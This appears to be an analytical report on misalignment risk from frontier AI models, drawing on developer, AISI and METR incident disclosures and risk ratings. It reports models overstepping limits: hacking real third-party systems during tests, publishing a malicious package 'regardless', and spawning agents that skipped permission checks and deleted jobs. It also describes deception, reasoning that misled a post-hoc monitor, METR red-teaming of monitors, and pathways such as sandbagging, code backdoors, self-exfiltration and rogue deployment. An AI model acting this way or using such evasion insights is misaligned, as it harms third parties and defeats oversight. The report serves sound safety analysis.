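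The incidents show that a model can do serious harm while pursuing the task it was given, with no sign of a goal of its own. They also changed Anthropic's view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be. But we can't infer from them how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and the models had been instructed to attack something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

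Nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if AISI repeated the exercise, because the runs influenced one another. AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the catalogued actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

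Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, which gives a much lower rate. Software first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This search has the opposite weakness, because many of the reviewed sessions probably offered no route to an outside system, so even a reckless model could not have broken into one. METR (2026) likewise reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

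Cybersecurity tests are also unusually likely to bring out this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

The underlying tendency also appears outside hacking. Anthropic simulated ordinary engineering work that the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment, and Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would need to know how often people give models tasks that the models cannot complete within the rules. Anthropic also does not know how often the conditions behind its simulated hacking failures arise in real use.

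### Errors in the tests and faults in the model

The people running the tests made serious mistakes. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. It also didn't specify in its prompts which systems were off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it from ending the task. When Anthropic replayed the research model's session and gave the model an explicit way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of learning that its target was gone.

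AISI made mistakes too. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and it had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended, which is good evidence that the faulty instructions were not the only cause.

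On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. A month later, it also named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

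Experiments on the Mythos 5 session support the later diagnosis. Anthropic showed each result from the session in isolation to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the session, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1 percent as real. Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, but it mostly failed to do so once it was pursuing a plan.

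Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real, or at least considered it possible, from about 11 to 88 percent. Yet the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. In one, it wrote that the repository looked either real or like a very complete simulation and that it was "proceeding regardless". When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not publish the package by that route, but it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

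The misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet and perhaps why it was confused at first, but not why it continued after acknowledging that the target might be real.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), where they ran simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

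Neither investigator is neutral, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed the exercise that went wrong. Their agreement is still persuasive, because AISI admitted its own errors and Anthropic withdrew an explanation more favorable to its model. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases independently.

### Actions that are harder to follow

The Mythos 5 session also shows how a capable model can mislead a monitor that checks its work. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor that reviews sessions afterwards, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. It flagged about 50 percent when researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. The model's argument that everything was simulated had evidently persuaded the monitor as well.

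Opus 4.7 was easier to catch. It wrote openly that its target was a real website, and the monitor flagged about half of its actions during the attack.

Human readers had trouble too. Anthropic's July account relied on what the models had written about their beliefs, and in September the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed, and an investigator who reads every line of a false record can still misunderstand what happened.

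Greater capability did not always make the problem worse. The monitor caught the research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, though probably only because that model noticed the harm and described it. It is also unclear how much skill a misleading argument takes. Mythos 5 was hard to monitor partly because its reasoning was biased, and a less capable model could have the same bias. Still, a weaker model would have had more trouble sustaining a plausible story through nearly 1,900 actions.

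### When better judgement outweighs greater power

Better judgement outweighs the growth in s × u only if p falls by a larger factor. Greater capability could lower p in two main ways.

One way greater capability can prevent failures is by helping a model finish its work honestly. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after failing against its proper target, and the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off access to its target. A more skilled model might have completed both exercises without leaving the practice network. But skill cannot help with an impossible task, such as retrieving data from a machine that has shut down, and harder assignments bring new problems that a model can't solve.

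The other way is by helping a model understand its situation. This would probably have helped Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic added a notice to the system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. Much of the remaining interaction was harmless browsing. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. A model that had considered who owned the system might have stopped without being told to.

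Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Greater understanding does little to prevent such actions if the model recognizes that they are transgressive and continues anyway.

A reminder of the rules helped for only a short time. When the last message before a harmful step stated which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays. When three turns of its own work separated that message from the harmful step, it stopped in only 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that the model builds up a kind of momentum and continues mainly because it has already been doing so. This momentum has more time to build during long tasks, and capable models are given the longest ones.

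Anthropic also built simulated tests based on the incidents. In the hacking test, the only solution was outside the permitted scope, and severely harmful actions included deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second test was the engineering work described above.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Tried to leave its restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
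| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Greater capability did not reliably improve judgement in these tests. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.6, but it did far worse in the hacking test and about the same in the engineering test. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, never tried to leave its restricted environment but still acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs.

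Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in the hacking test about 2.5 times as often as Mythos 5.1. With equally good safeguards, Mythos 5.1's expected harm in such situations would be lower unless each failure did more than 2.5 times as much damage, which seems unlikely for two closely related models. But Mythos 5.1 failed more often than Opus 4.6 in the hacking test and could do more harm when it failed, so its judgement in that kind of situation has not kept up with its capability.

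These percentages are rough because the investigator model is used to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

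Anthropic has direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It trained another version of Mythos 5 from a point midway through the original training, with more exercises in appropriate boundaries. Some exercises of this kind set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions came from the same partly trained model, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement.

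Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Staff also found the version without them much more usable. The company now considers that decision a mistake. Usefulness and restraint can conflict, since users want a model that keeps trying but also stops when it should.

OpenAI's recent models give another reason not to expect judgement to improve with capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had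 beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. In hacking exercises, at least, GPT-6 Astra oversteps its instructions more often than its predecessors and has the skill to do serious damage when it does.

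## How far a model is deployed and what protects those it can affect

The same model can be nearly harmless in a chat window but dangerous when it can change a company's servers. Deployment reach covers this difference. Its five parts enter the formula for expected harm (N × p × s × u) in different ways.

| Part of reach | A possible measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | Sessions or actions per week | More occasions for failure (N) |
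| Number and kind of users | Who they are and what tasks they bring | More varied situations, which change the failure rate (p) |
| Permissions | Systems the model may read, change or delete | More damage from one failure (s) |
| Autonomy | How much of a task the model plans and carries out itself | Longer, harder tasks, which can change both p and s |
| Time between human checks | Minutes or actions between reviews | More damage before anyone steps in (u) |

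Autonomy and the time between checks often rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. An agent may plan a whole project while a person approves every step, or it may repeat one fixed routine for a week with nobody watching.

The interval between checks determines how long a mistake can continue. If failures happen at random moments, the average delay before a person looks is half the interval. An agent that acts three times a minute therefore takes about 15 more actions before anyone sees the problem if a person checks every ten minutes, and about 720 if a person checks every eight hours.

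In its April risk update, Anthropic judged that the likelihood of serious harm depends heavily on what work models do and how closely people oversee it. The company would consider such harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and users reviewed everything closely. It would be more concerned if models routinely carried out large technical projects with very little oversight, as senior employees do.

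### Public release is a poor measure of reach

A model can have substantial reach before its developer releases it, as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic gave its staff the first version on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Nearly all the significant incidents in internal use involved versions earlier than the final one, so a list of public releases would not have included the model when most of those incidents occurred.

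After the announcement, Anthropic kept outside access to the model limited but used it extensively itself for research, training other models and security, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the risk update, so Anthropic did not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of them. Anthropic left outside use out of the analysis because access was so restricted. Its April rating therefore describes risk almost entirely from the company's own use of the model.

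In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a later model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Measuring reach by counting customers would have missed all of Model 2's use.

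Anthropic introduced Model 2 in stages, starting in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but pointed out that the review before internal use is much shorter than the one before a public release, and that its evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. If internal use poses the greatest danger, the more thorough review comes too late.

Anthropic considers outside use of its models less risky than internal use. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company argued in August that customers use its most capable models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do. The argument is reasonable for the threat Anthropic was rating, in which a model tampers with the development of later AI systems. A model working inside the company can access training data, safety research and the code behind its successors, so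 one failure there could eventually affect people who never used the model. The argument is weaker for ordinary damage, because some customers have hospital records or bank accounts that a model could delete, and Anthropic's staff do not.

A developer can also release one model in several forms. In June, Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a restricted group. Neither simply has the greater reach, because Fable 5 has more users but Mythos 5 can do more for each user.

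A model can also reach more people than its developer intended. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. An assessment based on the official list of partners would have missed these users.

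### How good behaviour earns wider use

People usually decide how much to trust a tool by the mistakes they have seen it make. Suppose a team tolerates ten noticeable failures a week and gives a model more work until it reaches that number. If the next model fails half as often, the team gives it twice as much work, and the number of failures, N × p, stays at ten. With the better-aligned model, the team finishes more work but sees no fewer failures, and expected harm rises if each failure is more severe.

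Rare failures make this worse, because the team can't see them often enough to take them into account. Suppose minor failures become ten times rarer and severe ones only twice as rare. A team that judges the model by its minor failures will give it ten times as much work, and each decision to trust it will look sensible, but there will be five times as many severe failures.

No company follows such a simple rule. Teams run out of useful tasks or computing power, and an incident that frightens people can reverse the process. Wider use also helps safety by uncovering failures that tests miss. Staff use of early Mythos Preview versions, for example, revealed problems that Anthropic's 24-hour review had missed. But when a failure is discovered this way, someone has already been exposed to it.

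### The levee effect

Flood researchers have studied a similar process for decades. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Once the land seems safe, people build on it, so a flood that gets over the levee destroys far more than it would have before. Researchers call this the levee effect, and they call the general pattern the safe development paradox.

Protection can backfire if it leads people to put enough additional property at risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose $10 million of property stands on land that floods once in 20 years on average, and each flood destroys everything. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. A levee that reduces the frequency to once in 200 years cuts the expected loss to $50,000 a year if nobody builds more. If new building raises the value of the property to $150 million because of the levee, the expected loss becomes $750,000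 a year.

Property has to grow more than tenfold before the average loss is higher than it was without the levee, but even the first new house makes the worst case worse. A levee can therefore reduce a town's average losses even while the town is heading for its largest disaster.

The effect of levees on urban growth is hard to measure. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* started with satellite images that suggested building on flood plains in four American places, including Louisville, Kentucky, and Chico, California. It reports that nobody had objectively measured how levees and urban growth affect each other. Many factors drive a town's growth, which made the levee's share hard to isolate. A growing town is also more likely to get a levee, so growth after construction doesn't prove that the levee caused it.

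A better approach compares protected land with similar unprotected land, before and after construction. Such studies have linked American levees to a rise in the value of housing at risk. They have also found an effect that has little to do with new building. Once officials accredit a levee, owners behind it no longer have to buy flood insurance, so many drop it and are then less able to recover from a flood.

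Whether there has been a broader rush to build on flood plains is disputed. *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows*, an article carried by the Association of State Floodplain Managers, describes a national survey of building between 2001 and 2019. The survey contradicted the common belief that construction in flood zones was booming, and suggested that academics and journalists had drawn the wrong lessons from recent decades. It covered flood plains in general, so it doesn't refute the levee effect. But it is good evidence that building on risky land is not inevitable, and that a levee need not lead to a larger disaster if a town also controls what is built behind it.

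### Does the same thing happen with AI?

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's statement that it gave Mythos Preview more freedom because the model had proved reliable and well aligned. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make this up, and it matches the basic pattern of the levee effect.

It is also one company's description of one model, and it does not measure how much the permissions or the intervals between checks changed. It has the same problem as the levee studies, because Mythos Preview was both better behaved and far more capable than Opus 4.6. Staff might have given Mythos Preview more freedom because it could finish longer tasks, even if its behaviour had not improved.

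A developer could try to separate the two causes by comparing models of similar capability but different alignment. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are a promising pair, since Anthropic judged Opus 5 better aligned than the model underlying Fable 5 but no more capable overall. If staff who used both for similar work gave Opus 5 wider permissions, that would suggest trust was the cause. The developer would need records of permissions, session length and how often people intervened, and would have to account for differences in price and speed.

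Changes in code review are also consistent with the levee story, but don't confirm it. In August, Anthropic described a review process for new code that relied on Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz inferred that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. Greater trust could explain that, but so could the amount of code that AI now writes, which may be more than people have time to read.

In April, however, Anthropic wrote that its staff did not blindly trust Mythos Preview and usually reviewed its work, even on tasks lasting a day. The staff knew its common mistakes, such as writing insecure code or overstating research results, so they had a reason to check. Anthropic considered this everyday suspicion an important form of monitoring.

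If visible mistakes keep people alert, a successor model that makes fewer of them will weaken this protection without anyone deciding to.

An AI levee effect is therefore plausible, but the evidence is limited. One developer has described it happening, and nobody has shown how large it is. A developer can still guard against it by setting permissions according to the damage a model could do and keeping them unchanged when its record improves.

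### Safeguards inside the company

The unmitigated fraction, u, depends largely on whether safeguards block a model's harmful actions, whether anyone notices them, and whether those who notice can undo them.

Anthropic's main monitoring system scans records of internal use after the fact. According to the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, one monitor scans what the model writes for most staff who use the common agent tools. A second monitor, which also has access to the session history, checks about a quarter of the potentially harmful actions in the common coding tools and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

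A quarter goes further than it might seem. If a session contains ten such actions and the system samples each one independently, the chance that the monitor sees at least one is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94 percent

At a rate of 0.2 percent, the chance is about 2 percent. A single figure for "monitoring coverage" would hide this difference, and the second figure matters if the less common tools also have unusual permissions.

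The monitors can flag an action without a person ever reviewing it. They flag far more than people can read, so a filter removes most of the flags, and researchers review about 50 sessions a week. In April, Anthropic tested the filter by mixing five staged examples of bad behaviour into a day of traffic. Four reached a researcher, an encouraging result from a very small sample. The filter had also removed the monitor's flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, because it screened for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

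Losses at each stage add up. Suppose that a monitor sees 80 percent of harmful sessions and flags 90 percent of those, that the filter passes on 80 percent of the flags, and that staff can then undo 90 percent of the damage. The share of harm that the system prevents is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

so u is about 0.48. Every stage looks good by itself, yet nearly half the harm remains.

Another mass deletion, which Anthropic disclosed in August, got past all of these protections. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, people discovered the deletion because of the damage it caused. Anthropic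 believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

The case reveals a good deal about vulnerability but little about the model's alignment, since the deletion may have been an honest mistake. Anthropic had tested its monitors at length, but none covered the place where the failure happened. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, although its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

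Another gap is in the monitoring of tests and training. In April, Anthropic's main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, so nobody noticed at the time that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations. Anthropic could search for such incidents months later because it had kept records of most evaluations.

A developer can also lose a safeguard without knowing it. For almost a year, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for outside workers who rated its models. By the time Anthropic found the error, about 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the record of what they would have caught. The filters guarded against misuse, and Anthropic found no sign of it when it reviewed the conversations it had kept. But an assessor working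 from a list of safeguards would have counted the filters as present the whole time.

### What people can undo

Monitoring after the fact works only if the harm can still be repaired. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or remove a flaw from its code, but it cannot take back a secret that a model has posted publicly. In April, Anthropic described its monitoring as a significant layer of defence "against the threats that we can recover from".

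For those threats, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out Anthropic's argument in four steps. A model that takes harmful actions will probably do so repeatedly. Some of those actions will probably happen where a monitor can see them. Anthropic will then probably detect at least one, and if it does, it will probably prevent the catastrophe.

Repetition helps the defender. If the defender has a 30 percent chance of detecting each attempt, the chance of detecting at least one in ten is 97 percent. This assumes that detections are independent, which they won't be if all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot.

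Each further attempt at an irreversible action raises the chance that one succeeds, and detecting later attempts can't undo that success. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument for irreversible threats, and concentrates on two: a model copying itself to computers outside the company, and a group of agents that keeps running inside the company without permission. Anthropic expects to catch and stop either one before it causes a catastrophe. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, particularly for a model as capable as Model 2 once it had escaped. He has the stronger argument, because a company can test its detection many times but has no experience of recovering an escaped model.

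The response also depends on which failures staff think are worth pursuing. In April, Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to a major incident. This is a reasonable way to choose when time is limited, but tests are worst at finding rare failures, so the company could easily leave an early warning uninvestigated. It had not evaluated how well its investigations would catch a misaligned model or lead to an effective fix.

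### What METR found at four companies

Almost everything above comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. The main outside check is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which compares a company's agents with the safeguards around them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had in February and March, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be disclosed, and then published its own conclusions without needing the companies' approval.

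METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment (one running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

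In early 2026, safety depended partly on the companies' ability to respond. An agent with the same skills and tendencies would have been more dangerous in an organisation that never investigated.

METR's more detailed findings explain why the agents fell between these two limits:

- **Ability.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when it was cheap to check progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
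- **Behaviour.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Monitoring.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and a capable opponent could defeat them.

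The last finding rests partly on an exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could think in private. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have raised the alarm almost immediately. Models at the time needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR considered a similar attack very difficult for them. That protection will last only as long as models need to write down their reasoning and the writing reflects what they are doing.

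METR disclosed the limits of the exercise. Until it approved the release of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and said this affected some of its decisions.

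These limits would tend to make the published account slightly more favorable than the full one. They weaken the central finding less, because it was already unfavorable. The finding's age is a bigger problem. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

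### How quickly society can repair the damage

A developer's safeguards cannot protect a hospital once a harmful action has reached it. The damage then depends on how quickly the hospital, its suppliers and everyone else can respond. Gandhi and colleagues would measure this ability partly by how quickly organisations install software fixes.

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to look for weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). No misaligned model was involved, but a website with an unrepaired flaw is equally exposed whether the attacker is a criminal or an agent that has overstepped its task.

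Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong, so publishing one starts a race between them and the sites that need to install it. If a fifth of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix each day, about a third are still vulnerable after five days. If half install it each day, only about 3 percent are still vulnerable. These rates are hypothetical, not measurements of what happened with PHP, but they show how much the speed of repair matters even when the flaw and the attackers are the same.

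News of the flaws also leaked early, which gave defenders less time. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This reduced their exposure while they dealt with the vulnerability, but it also shut out some of their readers. A small shop whose website nobody has maintained for three years probably can't make that choice as quickly as a large organisation can.

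By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). This is mildly encouraging, but five days is a short time, and break-ins by intruders who stay hidden don't get reported.

AI helped researchers find the flaws before criminals were known to be using them, which is the kind of work Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview to do. It also made people fear that attackers could exploit the flaws faster than before. Over time, finding and fixing old flaws should make society less vulnerable. In the short run, though, each discovery creates work for thousands of organisations, and models can now find flaws faster than many of them can make repairs.

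### Cutting exposure on purpose

Developers can reduce what a model is able to reach without waiting for better training or for the rest of the world to become more resilient. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in autumn 2026, after their models got into places they should not have.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Removing internet access reduces exposure, and the faster halt reduces vulnerability by limiting how much a model can do after someone notices a problem. An agent that acts three times a minute would take one or two more actions in those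 35 seconds.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Such a restriction takes effect at once and works even if nobody understands why the model misbehaves. If the barrier holds, a model that is just as reckless as before can no longer damage a stranger's website during a test. Capability still matters because a more capable model may find a way through the barrier, as OpenAI's models did in July.

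The restriction also hampers safety research, because a model that works only with an imitation of the internet has more chances to notice that it is being tested, and testers learn less about how it would behave on the real internet. Developers could restore some realism by allowing access to a few real sites whose owners have agreed to it. Neither company's restriction applies to the work that customers give these models, much of which requires internet access.

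## The evidence behind a single risk rating for a model

Anthropic has used much the same short description of the misalignment risk from its leading models since October 2025, though the models, their uses and the evidence about them have changed far more.

| Date | Models | Rating | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | First rating |
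| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Newer model |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Model, use, safeguards and confidence |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Low | Newer model, wider release |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low, raised from very low | Confidence |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first verdict, as practice for obligations the company might take on later. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance against harm that would require working reliably for a long time without detection, but weaker reassurance against one-off actions.

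Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same verdict in February. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that the model had occasionally sent unauthorised emails and aggressively collected login tokens. Anthropic attributed this to the model's efforts to complete its tasks. The company argued that its experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect hidden goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 opened its case on sabotage with the same claims.

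Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and staff used it more autonomously, both of which raised the risk. Better monitoring and alignment testing lowered it. Anthropic was also less confident than before. It had relied partly on continuity, the idea that a new model will probably resemble predecessors that showed no hidden goals, and the large jump from Opus 4.6 weakened that argument.

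The next change is hard to date. Anthropic's rating in April was "very low", but in June the company wrote of Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low". Axios reported that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Either "low" in June was loose shorthand for "very low", or Anthropic had already raised the rating and announced it late.

Anthropic attributed the August change to increased uncertainty after models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. But one of those break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That was before Anthropic rated the risk from either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview "very low". The move to "low" therefore partly corrects the company's view of earlier models, so it doesn't measure how much risk grew between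 April and August.

### How Anthropic rated Mythos Preview

Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It judged the chance of an attempt using evidence from tests, training and early staff use, and the chance of success using evidence about monitoring and security.

Anthropic then applied both assessments to six pathways. Each pathway is something a model could do inside the company that would make a later catastrophe more likely, though it would not be a catastrophe in itself. For each one, Anthropic listed and graded mitigating factors, which are reasons to expect no major harm.

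| Pathway | What the model would do | Moderate factors | Weak factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly badly, again and again | 2 | 2 |
| Targeted undermining | Tamper with a few important experiments or systems | 2 | 1 |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupt the data from which its successors learn | 1 | 2 |
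| Self-exfiltration | Copy a model to outside computers and run it there | 2 | 2 |
| Rogue internal deployment | Run unmonitored on the company's own computers | 1 | 3 |

Anthropic graded 11 factors moderate, 10 weak and none strong. The overall risk can still be rated "very low", because several partial defences may combine into a good one, but the company gave no rule for combining them. The labels "moderate" and "weak" also fit very different estimates of the remaining risk. If a moderate factor removes half of the risk that remains and a weak one removes a fifth, the four factors against a rogue deployment leave about 26 percent of the original risk. If a moderate factor removes nine tenths and a weak one removes half, they leave about 1 percent.

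Some of the factors still allow considerable harm. One moderate factor against sandbagging is that people check the model's work. On projects that are someone's main priority, Anthropic expected these checks to keep a sandbagging model from reversing the overall conclusion or more than quadrupling the time needed to build a given experiment or safeguard correctly. That leaves room for a fourfold delay to safety research, which would be a serious loss if capabilities research continued at full speed.

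A "likely lack of propensity" appears under all six pathways, and Anthropic graded it moderate for five of them. Anthropic graded it weak for rogue deployment because a model might set one up just to get around a usage limit that was holding up its task. Rogue deployment is also the pathway closest to how early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved.

Anthropic found no hidden goals in Mythos Preview and considered three explanations. The model might have no unknown dangerous tendency, it might be hiding one, or it might have one that the tests did not bring out. Anthropic thought hiding was unlikely because the model seemed too poor at keeping secrets and at reasoning without leaving a trace. Anthropic could not rule out a tendency that appears only in unusual situations, but it had studied how its staff used the model in real work, which probably included opportunities for every pathway.

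This evidence gave Anthropic "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six. That does not establish that an attempt is very unlikely, so the rating also relies on attempts failing or doing limited damage if they succeed. For self-exfiltration, the company argued that what it would learn from catching a model trying to escape might outweigh the damage from a successful escape. That argument is plausible for a model that could barely keep itself running after escaping, but it becomes dangerous as models get better at doing so.

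### The August argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August explains the reasoning more explicitly. It covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as of July 15 and defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It also adds two risk pathways outside Anthropic, in which a model undermines research at another large AI developer or decisions in a major government.

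The total is a sum:

Risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic breaks each of the first three terms into a product:

Probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × unmitigated fraction

Eight claims, paraphrased here, support the conclusion that the sum is small:

1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the ability to reason or act in ways that oversight would not notice.
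2. Known misalignment has low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that is unknown and depends on context has low expected harm.
5. Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger.
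8. Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose poses low risk.

Claims 2 to 6 fill in the three products as follows.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
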